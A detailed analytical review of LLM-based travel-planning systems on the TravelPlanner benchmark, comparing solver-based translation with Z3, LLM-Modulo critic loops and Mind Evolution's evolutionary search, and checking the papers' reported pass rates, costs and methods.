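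Adding the JSON step cut GPT-4's failures on the test requests from 98 to 30. The step changes only how the model reads the request, and the solver and database stayed the same, so most of the failures in the simpler version must have started with the translation. Mistral-Large's pass rate rose even more, as it passed 152 validation tasks instead of 120.

Even with JSON, Mistral-Large delivered no plan for 27 of the 180 validation tasks. In about half of these failures, the traveller had asked for any room except a shared one, and the model wrote code that looked for a room type called "not shared room", which doesn't exist in the database. Hao and colleagues attribute this error to the lack of such a request in the examples, but the prompt they print for the simpler version includes one, in the Colorado example. GPT-4 and Claude handled the wording correctly.

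The pass rate also depends somewhat on how the prompts are worded. It was 86.7% with paraphrased prompts, in which "Run CitySearch" became "Execute CitySearch" and "Set" became "Define". GPT-4 scored higher than that on either dataset with the original prompts. The paraphrasing didn't change the logic of the worked examples, so the drop again comes from the model.

The revised paper gives GPT-4 a macro pass rate of 98.9% for hard constraints on the validation set, or 178 plans. This cannot be right, because the delivery rate is 95.0%, or 171 plans, and a task without a plan can't meet its hard constraints. The figure doesn't work as a share of delivered plans either, since 169 out of 171 is 98.8%. It is probably left over from the first version of the paper, which has the same 98.9% next to a delivery rate of 99.4%. The final pass rate of 93.3%, or 168 plans, is consistent with the delivery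 rate.

Hao and colleagues measured cost and running time on the validation set with the JSON step included. With GPT-4, each request cost $0.74 and took 246 seconds on average. The model spent about 5 seconds on the JSON record, 35 on the steps and 167 on the code, and Z3 took 38 seconds to find a plan. These times cover the 179 requests that produced a plan, and the remaining request hit the 30-minute limit. At these prices, the whole validation set costs about $133.

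The model takes up most of the running time, even though it only translates the request into constraints. The solver finds the valid plan that the model could not find by itself, and takes well under a minute on average. Hao and colleagues warn that the solver could take much longer on a larger database, or on requests with very few valid plans.

### The unstated rules are in the examples

The first version of the paper compares the system with three results from the TravelPlanner launch, the best of which was 4.4%. The comparison is uneven because the solver-based system starts with knowledge that the launch agents didn't have.

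Hao and colleagues wrote TravelPlanner's unstated commonsense constraints into their three examples and the sample code. The code compares each room's minimum stay with the number of nights, prevents restaurants and attractions from repeating, and rules out the traveller's own car if any journey is by air or taxi. It also uses arrival times to assign meals to cities. For example, a traveller who reaches a new city after 10 in the morning has breakfast in the previous one.

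The sample code also contains the price formulas, such as $0.05 per kilometre for each car and $1 per kilometre for each taxi, which holds up to four people, so the model only has to adapt them to the size of the party.

The researchers also tuned the prompts on other requests from the training set. They gave Claude an extra sentence about house rules, because it had mixed up travelling with children under 10 and a ban on such children. For Mistral-Large, they added more sample code and told it to avoid certain loops it tended to get wrong. The benchmark allows such tuning, but the scores therefore describe a system tuned for this test.

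How much of the jump from 4.4% to 90.2% could the rules alone explain? The launch results allow a rough estimate. With the data supplied, GPT-4-Turbo met all the hard constraints on 23.1% of the test tasks, and those constraints were in the request for it to read. That rate counts plans with invented or missing entries as failures. About 73% of the plans were free of both faults, if the two occurred independently, so among these the rate was about

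$$\frac{0.231}{0.73} \approx 0.32$$

A version of GPT-4-Turbo that never broke a commonsense rule, but handled budgets, rooms and cuisines as before, would thus have passed roughly a third of the tasks, far more than 4.4% but far less than 90.2%. The obvious explanation for the rest of the gain is exact arithmetic combined with a search that can revise any choice. The one-third estimate is crude, because a model that knew the rules might also have made different choices about rooms and money. Giving the launch agents the same rules in plain words, without a solver, would be a cleaner test.

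*TripCraft*, a 2025 benchmark paper, makes a different objection, arguing that Hao and colleagues reported strong results but simplified the task by leaving out key constraints. Their list of constraints doesn't support this. It covers the budget, both kinds of room requirement, cuisine, transport, minimum stays, repetition and location. The reported scores also use TravelPlanner's own measures, under which plans that ignored a constraint would tend to fail.

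Hao and colleagues list the preparation as a limitation because encoding a problem from scratch takes careful design and a lot of time. They hope the system's ability to handle new constraints will reduce this effort.

### New constraints and new problems

To test that ability, they built a second travel dataset, UnsatChristmas. Each request is for an international trip in Christmas week of 2023 among ten popular cities, with flight data from Google Flights. Travellers can insist on non-stop flights, name the airlines they accept and ask for certain kinds of attraction, such as gardens or museums. TravelPlanner has none of these constraints. The researchers added a few lines of description to the prompt but no new worked examples, and the model wrote suitable steps, such as checking that every flight is non-stop.

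UnsatChristmas is an easier problem in other respects. It has no restaurants or hotels to choose from, and the prompt sets fixed prices of $30 for a meal and $100 for accommodation per person. The model also receives the new requests as JSON records, so this test doesn't measure how well it reads requests written in English.

The revised paper also applies the travel examples to four problems outside ordinary travel planning. Each has 25 randomly generated cases, and the system has to find the best solution, not just a valid one.

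| Problem | Task | Optimal solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Block Picking | Choose 10 different blocks of the permitted colours with the highest total score | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Task Allocation | Divide three kinds of job among three robots so that the last one finishes as early as possible | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Travelling salesman | Find the shortest path that visits ten cities once each | 25 of 25 (100%) |
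| Warehouse | Choose stations where a robot can do its tasks, with the shortest round trip | 18 of 25 (72%) |

These results are good evidence that the model can do more than fill in numbers in a travel template, but the prompts help it with some details that a programmer would otherwise have to get right. For the travelling salesman problem, the description instructs the model to assert that each city's index stays within the list, and to count only nine distances because the path doesn't return to its start.

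The solver guarantees a correct answer only to the problem as the model wrote it, and the following failures all came from errors in the model's translation. In two Block Picking cases, the model left out the stated requirement that the ten blocks be different, so the solver correctly followed the constraints it had and picked the same high-scoring blocks several times. In three Warehouse cases, the code used a station's position in a list instead of its number, so the solver minimised the wrong distances. Four other Warehouse programs required one variable to have two values at once, so the solver found no solution, although the original problem had one.

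### Requests that have no solution

Every TravelPlanner request has a valid plan, but real travellers often make requests that no plan can satisfy. A language model that writes plans directly cannot reliably detect this, whereas a solver can prove it and return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all be met together.

Hao and colleagues used this to build a repair loop. The model reads the core, looks up further information and suggests a change to the request. In one example, the solver reports an invalid flight on the first journey, from St. Petersburg, Florida, to Rockford, Illinois. The model finds no flights between the two cities, searches for places that do have a connection and proposes one as the new destination. The traveller can agree, refuse or explain a preference. Once the traveller agrees, the model edits the relevant part of the code and the solver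 runs again.

They tested the loop on 39 impossible requests from UnsatChristmas, 27 of which had more than one conflict, and on 12 TravelPlanner training requests that they had made impossible. They used simulated travellers instead of people. One accepted every suggestion, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the destination. The table gives the average percentage of requests that ended with a valid plan.

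| System | UnsatChristmas | Altered TravelPlanner requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, up to 20 suggestions | 81.6 | 91.7 |
| Full system, up to 10 suggestions | 78.6 | 85.0 |
| Without the solver's reasons | 63.7 | 80.0 |
| Without explanations from the traveller | 70.8 | 70.9 |
| Without the solver (No Solver) | 25.2 | 25.0 |

Removing the solver lowered the success rate by far the most. But without a solver to check its suggestions, the model also gets only one round, in which it may propose several changes together. The full system succeeded on 63.7% and 65.0% of the requests within three suggestions, so the lack of further rounds probably isn't the whole reason for the 25%. The experiment also covers only repair, so it doesn't show how the system would score on ordinary TravelPlanner requests if the model had the constraints in writing and no solver.

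The unsatisfiable core helped less consistently. For simulated travellers who refused to raise their budget, the system did better without the core, by one request on each dataset. A budget conflict involves almost every choice in the trip, so reporting it does little to narrow down what the model should change.

The effect of the traveller's explanations is also a bit smaller than the difference between the paper's averages, because the full system's average includes the always-agreeing traveller and the other average does not. When both averages cover the same travellers, the advantage on UnsatChristmas is 5.6 percentage points instead of the paper's 7.8.

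A repair counts as successful if the changed request has a valid plan. The prompt includes an instruction to keep changes minimal, but the success rate doesn't measure how much the traveller had to give up. In the tests with a fixed budget, each round took about 34 seconds and cost $0.65, and successful repairs needed 2.2 rounds on average.

### How later planners use solvers

*CRAFT* (2026), a paper on route planning, distinguishes two ways to use a language model with another program. As a parser, the model puts the request into a fixed structure, and the other program handles only the constraints its developers built in. As a code generator, the model writes the logic itself. *CRAFT* places Hao and colleagues' system among the code generators, although its JSON step also parses the request before the model writes code.

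Some later researchers have the model extract the requirements but not write the code. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) tests ways of changing an itinerary after something in it becomes unavailable. One of its systems follows Hao and colleagues but uses a fixed Z3 program that people wrote in advance. The model extracts the requirements in a single call, and the program does the rest. This removes the coding errors that made so many of Mistral-Large's plans fail, but the program can't handle a constraint that nobody anticipated.

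*To the Globe (TTG)* (2024) uses a related technique, mixed-integer linear programming. Each constraint is a linear equation or inequality, some variables must be whole numbers, and the solver looks for the solution that minimises or maximises a chosen quantity, such as cost. According to the survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a model translates the request and the solver computes the itinerary. This suits travellers who want the best plan instead of the first valid one, but someone has to write all the rules in linear form. *ItinBench* (2026), a separate planning benchmark, reports near-perfect results for a mixed-integer program it uses as a baseline, but notes that they required extensive preparation, task-specific code and prior human knowledge. The same caveat applies to the examples in Hao and colleagues' prompts.

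*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) criticises solver-based planning as hard to learn and poor at extracting information from ordinary language. Hao and colleagues had given the same two weaknesses as their reason for adding a language model. Whoever writes the examples still has to do the remaining work.

Within months, three of the four researchers tried to remove that burden. *Planning Anything with Rigor* (Hao, Zhang and Fan, 2024) introduced LLMFP, which gives the model a task description, some background data and a question, but no worked examples from that task. The model identifies the goal, variables and constraints, describes each variable in a structured record, and writes the SMT code. After the solver has run, the model checks its own work and, if it finds a mistake, corrects the first faulty step.

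LLMFP has to find unstated constraints by itself. In one task, a company buys coffee beans, roasts them and ships them to cafés. The description omits constraints such as that a roastery can't roast more beans than it receives and that quantities can't be negative. The prompt therefore tells the model to consider how each pair of variables might be related. Across nine tasks, LLMFP found the optimal solution in an average of 83.7% of cases with GPT-4o and 86.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best baseline, in which OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the plans directly, reached about 46%.

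This is the most direct answer to the objection about hand-written rules, but it applies only partly to TravelPlanner. Anyone can work out that coffee beans must arrive before they are roasted, but nobody could deduce that a travel plan fails if it repeats a restaurant, because the benchmark's designers chose that rule. Without examples, a model writing the TravelPlanner constraints would probably miss some of the eight rules, even if it programmed well.

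*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) also asks models to write Z3 code without showing them a worked encoding. Its prompt calls the model a Z3 expert, describes the problem and the available actions, and shows only what a finished plan should look like. In a variation, the model first encodes the basic problem and then edits the code to add a constraint, much like Hao and colleagues' repair loop.

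In December 2025, researchers were still comparing other approaches with solver-based systems. *TriFlow* (2025) reported 91.1% on the validation set with GPT-4o and treated a system it calls FormalVerify as the state of the art. FormalVerify appears to be Hao and colleagues' system, the simpler version of which had passed four more of the 180 tasks with the older GPT-4.

A stronger model with access to code doesn't necessarily use this method without being told to. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on a different travel benchmark, describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the model Opus 4.6 on 50 requests. The prompt encouraged it to use tools. In 42 of the runs it wrote no code or only trivial code, such as a command to print text, and in seven it wrote something useful, such as a calculation of the weekday. Its plans were worse than those the same model wrote directly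 and took about five times as long to produce. All the data were already in the prompt, and the task combined several loosely defined goals, which are harder to write as constraints than a budget or a minimum stay.

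## May to November 2024: programs that check drafts and send them back

A constraint solver needs the whole problem written as logic, but simpler programs can check a finished itinerary. For example, a program can test whether a plan stays within budget by adding up its prices. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built LLM-Modulo around such programs, which it calls critics. The language model writes a complete draft, each critic tests it against one constraint, and the model writes another if any critic finds a fault. In May 2024, this loop raised GPT-4's final pass rate on the 180 validation tasks from 4.4% to 20.6%.

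Kambhampati and colleagues named the system after satisfiability modulo theories, the technique behind the Z3 solver. They chose critics over a solver because a solver accepts only problems that fit its formal language, and its search can take a very long time. Critics are also easier to combine, since adding a rule about pets means writing one more program without changing the others.

### From draft to feedback

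Atharva Gundawar led both of the group's studies of LLM-Modulo on TravelPlanner, one from May 2024 and one from November. Both used sole-planning mode, so the model already had the data. In the May version, Gundawar and colleagues started from the prompt that Xie and colleagues had written and ran each round in five steps:

1. The model writes an itinerary.
2. A language model copies the itinerary into JSON, which the critics can read.
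3. A format critic checks that the JSON is valid and that no field is missing. It comes first because the other critics can't test a malformed plan.
4. The remaining critics test the commonsense and hard constraints. Each one accepts the plan or returns a message that describes the fault.
5. If there are any messages, a controller joins them together, adds them to the original prompt and starts the next round.

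The loop stops when all the critics accept a plan, or after ten rounds.

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish critics that report only that a plan has failed, critics that point out one fault, and critics that list every fault. The critics in the May system listed every fault. A critic could also propose a repair, such as a room that fits the dates, but the TravelPlanner critics only described what was wrong.

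The critics found that the Brooklyn room in GPT-4o-mini's draft for the three-day trip to Myrtle Beach had too long a minimum stay, and that the last day's breakfast was invalid or missing. The controller puts both messages into the next prompt, along with the same flights, rooms and restaurants as before. The model now has information that the launch agents lacked: the minimum-nights field is a rule.

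The messages don't include a solution, so the model still has to find a room in Myrtle Beach that accepts two nights. It also rewrites the whole itinerary and can introduce errors into parts that were correct. If it fills the missing breakfast with Twigly, where the traveller already has dinner on the first day, the new draft repeats a restaurant.

Another round can also expose a fault that the previous one hid, so a draft with two small faults can need more than one correction. The official scorer didn't check the $1,400 budget while the breakfast was invalid. Once the breakfast is valid, the scorer checks the budget, and a more expensive room might put the plan over it.

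### Soundness and completeness

Z3 is both sound and complete, given enough time. LLM-Modulo can be sound but not complete. Its soundness comes entirely from the critics, since a plan must pass all of them to be approved, so they must be correct and cover every rule. They also test the JSON copy instead of the original text, so a copying error could let a faulty itinerary through.

LLM-Modulo isn't complete. It can miss a valid plan because its critics can only accept plans that the language model proposes. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) explains the limits of generate-and-test systems in the same way, because a reliable tester can't make up for a generator that doesn't produce the right candidates.

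Kambhampati and colleagues give an example from Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. With feedback from VAL, a program that checks plans, a language model's success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds. When the actions and objects had misleading names, the rate reached only about 10%. VAL was just as reliable on the renamed puzzle, but the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

The TravelPlanner scores don't reflect the soundness guarantee. In the May study, the GPT-4 system delivered a plan for all 180 tasks but only 37 passed, so it must have submitted drafts that the critics had rejected. This doesn't affect the final pass rate, which counts both wrong and missing plans as failures, but it would matter to a traveller. If the system had returned only approved plans, 143 of the 180 requests would have received no plan.

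### The May study

Gundawar and colleagues ran the full loop with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. They also ran an ablation with GPT-3.5-Turbo to see what each group of critics contributed. In the ablation, the loop used only one group at a time and accepted any plan that satisfied that group.

| Model and critics | All commonsense constraints met (%) | All hard constraints met (%) | Final pass rate (%) | Plans passed, of 180 |
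|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, direct prompting | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, format only | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, hard only | 4.4 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, commonsense only | 16.7 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, all critics | 13.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, direct prompting | 25.6 | 24.4 | 4.4 | 8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, all critics | 40.6 | 39.4 | 20.6 | 37 |

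The final pass rates in the ablation rise steadily, but they represent only two, three, five and nine passing plans. Only the full set of critics is clearly better than direct prompting. The finding that GPT-3.5-Turbo in the loop beat GPT-4-Turbo without it is also uncertain, because the margin was one plan.

The commonsense critics alone raised the number of plans that met all eight commonsense rules from 7 to 30, while the hard critics alone raised the number that met all the hard constraints only from 5 to 10. This is probably because the commonsense messages gave GPT-3.5-Turbo rules it had not seen before, whereas the request already included the budget and room type. A repeated restaurant is also easier to fix than a total that is over budget, which can come from any combination of choices.

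Three checks found faults most often across the rounds: `valid_cost`, `is_valid_accommodation` and `is_valid_information`. Gundawar and colleagues match them to the budget, the room type and the validity of the itinerary's entries, respectively. The match with room type is doubtful, because only some of the medium and hard requests specify a room type, so such a check could hardly be among the most frequent to fail. A check on minimum stays would fit better, since GPT-4-Turbo had broken that commonsense rule more often than any other at the launch. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed the format critic more than GPT-4-Turbo did, but the loop usually resolved format errors within the first few rounds.

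The paper is inconsistent about which GPT-4 model produced the 20.6%. The results table and the text give GPT-4-Turbo, but an appendix lists `gpt-4-0613`, an older version from June 2023. The appendix is probably wrong, because the standard version of `gpt-4-0613` could take in only about 8,000 tokens and an average sole-planning prompt has 10,000.

### The November study

Six months later, the group tested the loop with newer models, again on the 180 validation tasks. The table gives final pass rates, with the number of plans in brackets.

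| Model | Direct prompting | LLM-Modulo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% (5) | 15.0% (27) |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% (15) | 23.9% (43) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% (8) | 25.0% (45) |

All three models improved a lot, but the better models ended up close together. With direct prompting, GPT-4o passed nearly twice as many tasks as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in the loop it passed two fewer. It also passed only six more than GPT-4-Turbo had in May, a difference that chance could explain. Even with a checker that never missed a fault, each of these models failed at least three quarters of the tasks.

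The largest further improvement came from removing options that the critics had already ruled out, which raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 21.1% (38 plans) to 36.1% (65 plans). The starting figure is five plans lower than the 43 in the main results, a difference small enough to arise between two runs of the same system.

For the Myrtle Beach trip, such a change would delete the Brooklyn room from the list. The model would no longer have to keep track of the room being unsuitable, and its prompt would be slightly shorter. Z3 does something similar when it adds a constraint forbidding a combination it has found impossible.

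Deleting an option is safe only if no valid plan could use it. A room with a three-night minimum can never fit a two-night trip, but a room that pushed one draft over budget might fit if the traveller drove instead of flying. Deleting the second room could stop the loop from finding the only valid plan.

### Feedback or extra attempts?

LLM-Modulo sends the model messages describing what was wrong with its draft, and allows up to ten drafts instead of one. Even if the model made no use of the messages, it would have up to ten chances to write a valid draft, and the critics would identify one if it did.

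A rough calculation shows how much the extra chances could be worth. Suppose that a model writes a valid plan for task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ each time it tries, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten drafts is valid is

$$1-(1-p_i)^{10}$$

Averaged over all the tasks, this is never higher than the value for the average probability *p̄*:

$$\frac{1}{180}\sum_{i=1}^{180}\left[1-(1-p_i)^{10}\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^{10}$$

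The two sides are equal only if all the tasks are equally hard for the model. If the model can almost never solve some of them, ten attempts at those rarely help, and the true figure is lower.

GPT-4-Turbo passed 4.4% of the tasks with one draft, so ten independent drafts could have reached at most about 37%. The same limit is 25% for GPT-4o-mini, 58% for GPT-4o and 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models scored well below these limits in the loop. GPT-3.5-Turbo passed nothing with direct prompting, but a model with a true pass rate of 0.5% per draft would fail all 180 drafts about 40% of the time. Ten drafts at that rate would give the 5% it reached in the loop. Extra attempts alone could therefore explain all the main results, though this doesn't prove that they did.

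The May results give another sign that the messages helped less than one might expect. The 143 GPT-4-Turbo plans that still failed after ten rounds met 86% of the commonsense constraints on average, and 25% of them met all eight. For the 172 plans that failed with direct prompting, the figures were 84% and 22%. If the model had steadily repaired its drafts, the plans that still failed after ten rounds should have been much closer to passing. The difference may be small partly because the tasks still unsolved by then are harder than average, which would hide some improvement.

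The ablation can't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of extra drafts because it changes both together. With only the format critic, the loop stops at the first well-formed plan, usually within a few rounds, but with all the critics it continues until a plan passes every test or the ten rounds run out. A better control, which the May study lacks, would let the model write ten fresh drafts without any messages and count a task as solved if the critics accepted at least one.

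In November, the group did compare different kinds of feedback, but on calendar scheduling, where the model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone. Each answer is a single time slot, so a model told only that it is wrong can try another. Planning a week in three cities involves dozens of linked choices, so the same feedback leaves far more possibilities open, and the calendar results may not carry over to TravelPlanner.

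The test that removed options is better evidence that the critics' findings matter. Removing options raised GPT-4o's score by 27 plans, most likely because the system used what earlier rounds had revealed, though the shorter prompt may also have helped. The result is stronger evidence for feedback that a program enforces than for feedback that a model only reads.

A stronger model may also make better use of the messages. Valmeekam and colleagues report that o1-preview rose from 10% to 65% in the same ten-round loop. That is about the most that ten independent attempts could be expected to reach, and it would be hard to get there without some benefit from feedback. They say they don't know how the model uses the critique.

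### The scorer inside the loop

LLM-Modulo's critics are the benchmark's own scoring code, so the system is told whether each draft passes before final grading. With this evaluator in the loop, the system receives messages that reveal the unstated commonsense rules, and it can stop when a draft passes. The agents at the launch had neither advantage, so the rise from 4.4% to 20.6% doesn't measure an improvement in the model's own planning.

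Kambhampati and colleagues keep humans out of the repeated prompting, partly because a person who can recognise the right answer may unconsciously guide the model to it. This is known as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. Critics taken from the scorer also guide the model, but openly and by fixed rules.

The benchmark's developers ban cheating, and on the *TravelPlanner Leaderboard* they reserve the right to disqualify results for several practices, including writing "direct hints of common sense" into prompts by hand and converting test requests into a structured format such as JSON "for optimization and unauthorized evaluation". They don't mention automatic critics. LLM-Modulo's messages do contain hints about common sense, but a program adds them to the prompt in response to a particular draft.

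The rule on structured requests affects LLM-Modulo more directly. Its budget critic needs the budget, which the validation set lists in a separate field, along with the number of travellers and other details. The test set omits these fields. In an appendix, Gundawar and colleagues describe extracting them from the English requests with GPT-4-Turbo, which looks like the conversion that the leaderboard prohibits. They report no test scores. Hao and colleagues similarly converted test requests to JSON for their solver.

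Despite this objection, there is no reason to forbid such checks in practice. Someone building a real travel assistant would want it to check that flights exist, that the costs add up and that a hotel accepts a two-night stay, and the assistant can look up this information before it shows the traveller a plan. Access to the scorer also isn't enough to solve the tasks. GPT-4-Turbo still failed almost four fifths of them after ten rounds of having its drafts checked against the exact rules.

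Gundawar and colleagues also tested whether a language model could write the critics. They gave GPT-4-Turbo the purpose of each critic, the format of a plan and descriptions of the available databases and functions. For the budget, the prompt asked for a function that adds up the cost of transport, meals and accommodation for the whole party. GPT-4-Turbo produced usable code for the budget, room type, cuisine and means of transport, and for four commonsense checks: complete information, varied restaurants, varied attractions and a valid itinerary. The code typically needed only small corrections, such as to syntax or function calls, to work as well as the existing critics.

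This makes critics easier to build, but someone still has to decide what they should check. The prompts included the purpose of each rule, so GPT-4-Turbo only had to turn it into code. Kambhampati and colleagues also report that a model, with light human supervision, could list the types of critic needed for travel plans. They don't report how close its list came to the benchmark's rules before people corrected it.

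The list of successful critics also omits minimum stays, house rules and conflicts between means of transport. Gundawar and colleagues don't report a pass rate for a loop that used only critics written by GPT-4-Turbo. That pass rate would show how much of the gain remains when the benchmark's own code is used only for grading.

The reply is also stronger for some rules than for others. Any careful developer would check the budget, but the ban on eating at the same restaurant twice comes from the benchmark's designers. Real requests are more varied still. Shao's *ChinaTravel*, a later benchmark, includes travel requirements from 1,154 people. Systems that combined a language model with symbolic programs satisfied the constraints on 37.0% of these human requests, ten times the rate of language models alone. Adding such programs therefore also helped with requests from real people, but the combined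 systems still failed on most of them.

### What the results show about planning

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can help with planning but cannot plan alone. To explain why, they divide planning into knowing the relevant facts and methods, such as what a trip involves, and assembling that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. They think language models are good at the first part, and that people often mistake a plausible outline for a plan that would work. They give the example of travel guidebooks generated with language models, which disappointed the people who bought them.

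Their case against self-checking comes from other tasks. One is graph colouring, where connected points in a network must have different colours. GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own solutions and tried again than when it submitted its first answer, because it rejected correct colourings and ended with wrong ones. The May study ran direct prompting on TravelPlanner but no version of LLM-Modulo in which the model acted as its own critic. Its results support using reliable external checks but don't show how well the model would have checked its own drafts.

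The results are also only weak evidence that language models cannot plan. With direct prompting, the models failed partly because the prompts did not state all the rules. In the loop, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 37 complete itineraries that met every constraint. Kambhampati and colleagues would describe these as guesses that passed a test, but a pass rate alone can't show whether they were. The low totals show that these models were unreliable planners, even with ten attempts and exact feedback, and that a traveller should not trust an unchecked draft from any of them.

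The claim that models can help has better support, since every model passed more tasks in the loop than alone. Kambhampati and colleagues also make the stronger claim that models are more useful as a source of candidate plans than as translators of problems for a solver, which they call "a severely limited role". On TravelPlanner, however, translation worked far better. Hao and colleagues' solver passed more than 90% of the tasks with GPT-4 as the translator.

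Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient when it can handle the problem. They recommend critics for problems that are too varied or loosely defined to express in a solver's formal language. One of their examples is mission planning at NASA, where people and programs each check a plan from one perspective and can report only that they have no objection. TravelPlanner is a poor test of that recommendation because its rules require only lookups, comparisons and sums, which a solver handles well.

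## January 2025: evolutionary search with up to 800 drafts per task

LLM-Modulo let a model write up to ten drafts per task. In January 2025, Lee, Fischer and colleagues at Google DeepMind and two universities raised the limit to 800 in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*. Their system, Mind Evolution, keeps a pool of plans and has the model build new ones from the best so far. They tested it in sole-planning mode, mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. Flash passed 5.6% of the 180 validation tasks with a single draft and 95.6% with Mind Evolution.

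### How the search works

Mind Evolution is a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a fitness score. Candidates with high scores are more likely to become parents. The program mixes features of the parents (crossover), makes some changes (mutation) and adds the results to the population. Many genetic algorithms work on strings of numbers, which a simple routine can cut and splice. In Mind Evolution, the candidates are itineraries, and a language model mixes them by reading the parents and writing a new plan.

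Each new line of drafts takes four steps:

1. A program, the evaluator, checks the existing plans. It deducts points for every broken constraint, so a valid plan scores zero and all others score less. It also lists the faults in plain English.
2. The system draws up to five parents at random, favouring those with higher scores. About one time in six it draws none, and the model starts from scratch.
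3. The model reads the parents and their faults, then plays two characters in one response. Jane analyses what went wrong and suggests repairs, and John writes a new plan.
4. The evaluator checks John's plan, and the model revises it in the same way three more times, which makes four drafts in all.

The paper calls Jane a critic, but she is a role for the language model, whereas LLM-Modulo's critics are programs.

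The random draw in step 2 uses a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. In its usual form, a plan *i* with score *s*ᵢ has the probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where *T* controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. With *T* = 1, the system picks a plan that scores −1 about seven times as often as one that scores −3. The weaker plan still has a chance, which is useful because it may contain the one affordable room.

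Mind Evolution runs the search on four separate populations, or islands. In each generation, every island holds five of these four-draft conversations. With at most ten generations, the limit is

$$10 \text{ generations} \times 4 \text{ islands} \times 5 \text{ conversations} \times 4 \text{ drafts} = 800 \text{ drafts}$$

The islands keep the plans varied, since a single population can soon fill up with near-copies of one promising plan. When an island finishes a generation, the system copies its five best plans to the next island, with the last island's plans going to the first. Every three generations, the system clears the two islands with the lowest average scores. It restarts them with five plans that the language model chooses from the 15 best overall, with an instruction to pick ones that differ substantially.

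The search stops when it finds a valid plan. If it finds none in ten generations, it returns the plan with the best score.

One example in the paper is a three-day trip from South Bend to Atlanta for two people with a budget of $1,500. They want four kinds of food, no driving and a room that allows parties. A parent plan includes a room for the first night only. The evaluator reports the missing night and a violation of the room's two-night minimum stay. The next draft fixes both faults by using the same room for both nights. It keeps the two flights but also changes several restaurants that the feedback had not mentioned, which can introduce new errors.

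### Scores and cost

Lee and colleagues compared Mind Evolution with two other ways of using up to 800 drafts. In best-of-N, the model writes independent drafts until the evaluator accepts one. In sequential revision, it writes ten independent drafts and revises each for up to 80 turns, with the same feedback and two characters as Mind Evolution. The costs in the table use prices from October 2024.

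| Method | Tasks passed | Final pass rate | Model calls per task | Input tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 10 of 180 | 5.6% | 1 | 9,000 | $0.001 |
| Best-of-800 | 100 of 180 | 55.6% | 472 | 4.44 million | $0.47 |
| Sequential revision | 149 of 180 | 82.8% | 280 | 35.53 million | $2.75 |
| Mind Evolution | 172 of 180 | 95.6% | 174 | 3.10 million | $0.29 |
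| Mind Evolution, then Gemini 1.5 Pro | 180 of 180 | 100% | 257 on the last 8 tasks | 3.25 million | $0.54 |
| Mind Evolution, test set | 952 of 1,000 | 95.2% | 167 | 3.02 million | $0.28 |
| Mind Evolution, then Gemini 1.5 Pro, test set | 999 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 67 on the last 48 tasks | 3.05 million | $0.33 |

The researchers reached 100% by running Mind Evolution again on the eight tasks that Flash failed, this time with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model. Slightly different settings allowed up to 960 drafts in this second search, so a task could use up to 1,760 drafts in total before it counted as a failure. In the paper's abstract, the researchers credit the top scores to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Flash had already solved more than 95% of the tasks on both sets.

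The paper's caption gives the token counts and costs in the Pro rows as averages over only the tasks left for Pro. This can't be right, because 3.25 million input tokens would cost about $4.06 at Pro's price. The figures fit if they are averages over all tasks and include both searches. In that case, the second search cost between five and six dollars for each of the eight validation tasks.

Sequential revision used far more input than the other methods because its prompts kept growing over long conversations. Mind Evolution cost little mainly because it ran on Flash, which was very cheap. It cost less than half as much as a single draft from the reasoning model o1-preview, which passed 11.7% of the tasks.

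Mind Evolution also worked with a model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, raising its pass rate on the validation tasks from 0% with a single draft to 79.4%. The same model had passed 15.0% in LLM-Modulo's ten-round loop. The two systems use different prompts as well as different numbers of drafts, so the extra drafts may not explain the whole difference.

### Why 800 independent drafts fell short

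At first sight, best-of-800 should have done much better. If every task had the same 5.6% chance of success per draft, the chance of solving it within 800 drafts would be

$$1-(1-0.056)^{800} \approx 1-10^{-20}$$

If every draft had a 5.6% chance of success, even 100 drafts per task would solve 99.7% of the tasks. The 5.6% is uncertain because it is based on only ten successful plans, but even at half that rate, 800 drafts would almost certainly solve any given task. Yet 80 of the 180 tasks remained unsolved, so the chance of success must differ enormously between tasks.

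Both scores would result if, for example, Flash had a 50% chance per draft of solving each of 18 tasks, a 1% chance on each of 82 others and practically none on the remaining 80. Its single-draft score would be about 5.5%, almost entirely from the 18 easy tasks. With 800 drafts per task, it would solve all of those and almost all of the 82, for a total of 55.6%.

The real spread was probably less tidy. If each draft has about a one in 1,150 chance of solving a task, the task has an even chance of being solved within 800 drafts. Flash solved slightly more than half the tasks, so the typical task must have had a chance of very roughly one in a thousand per draft, although the average over all tasks was one in eighteen.

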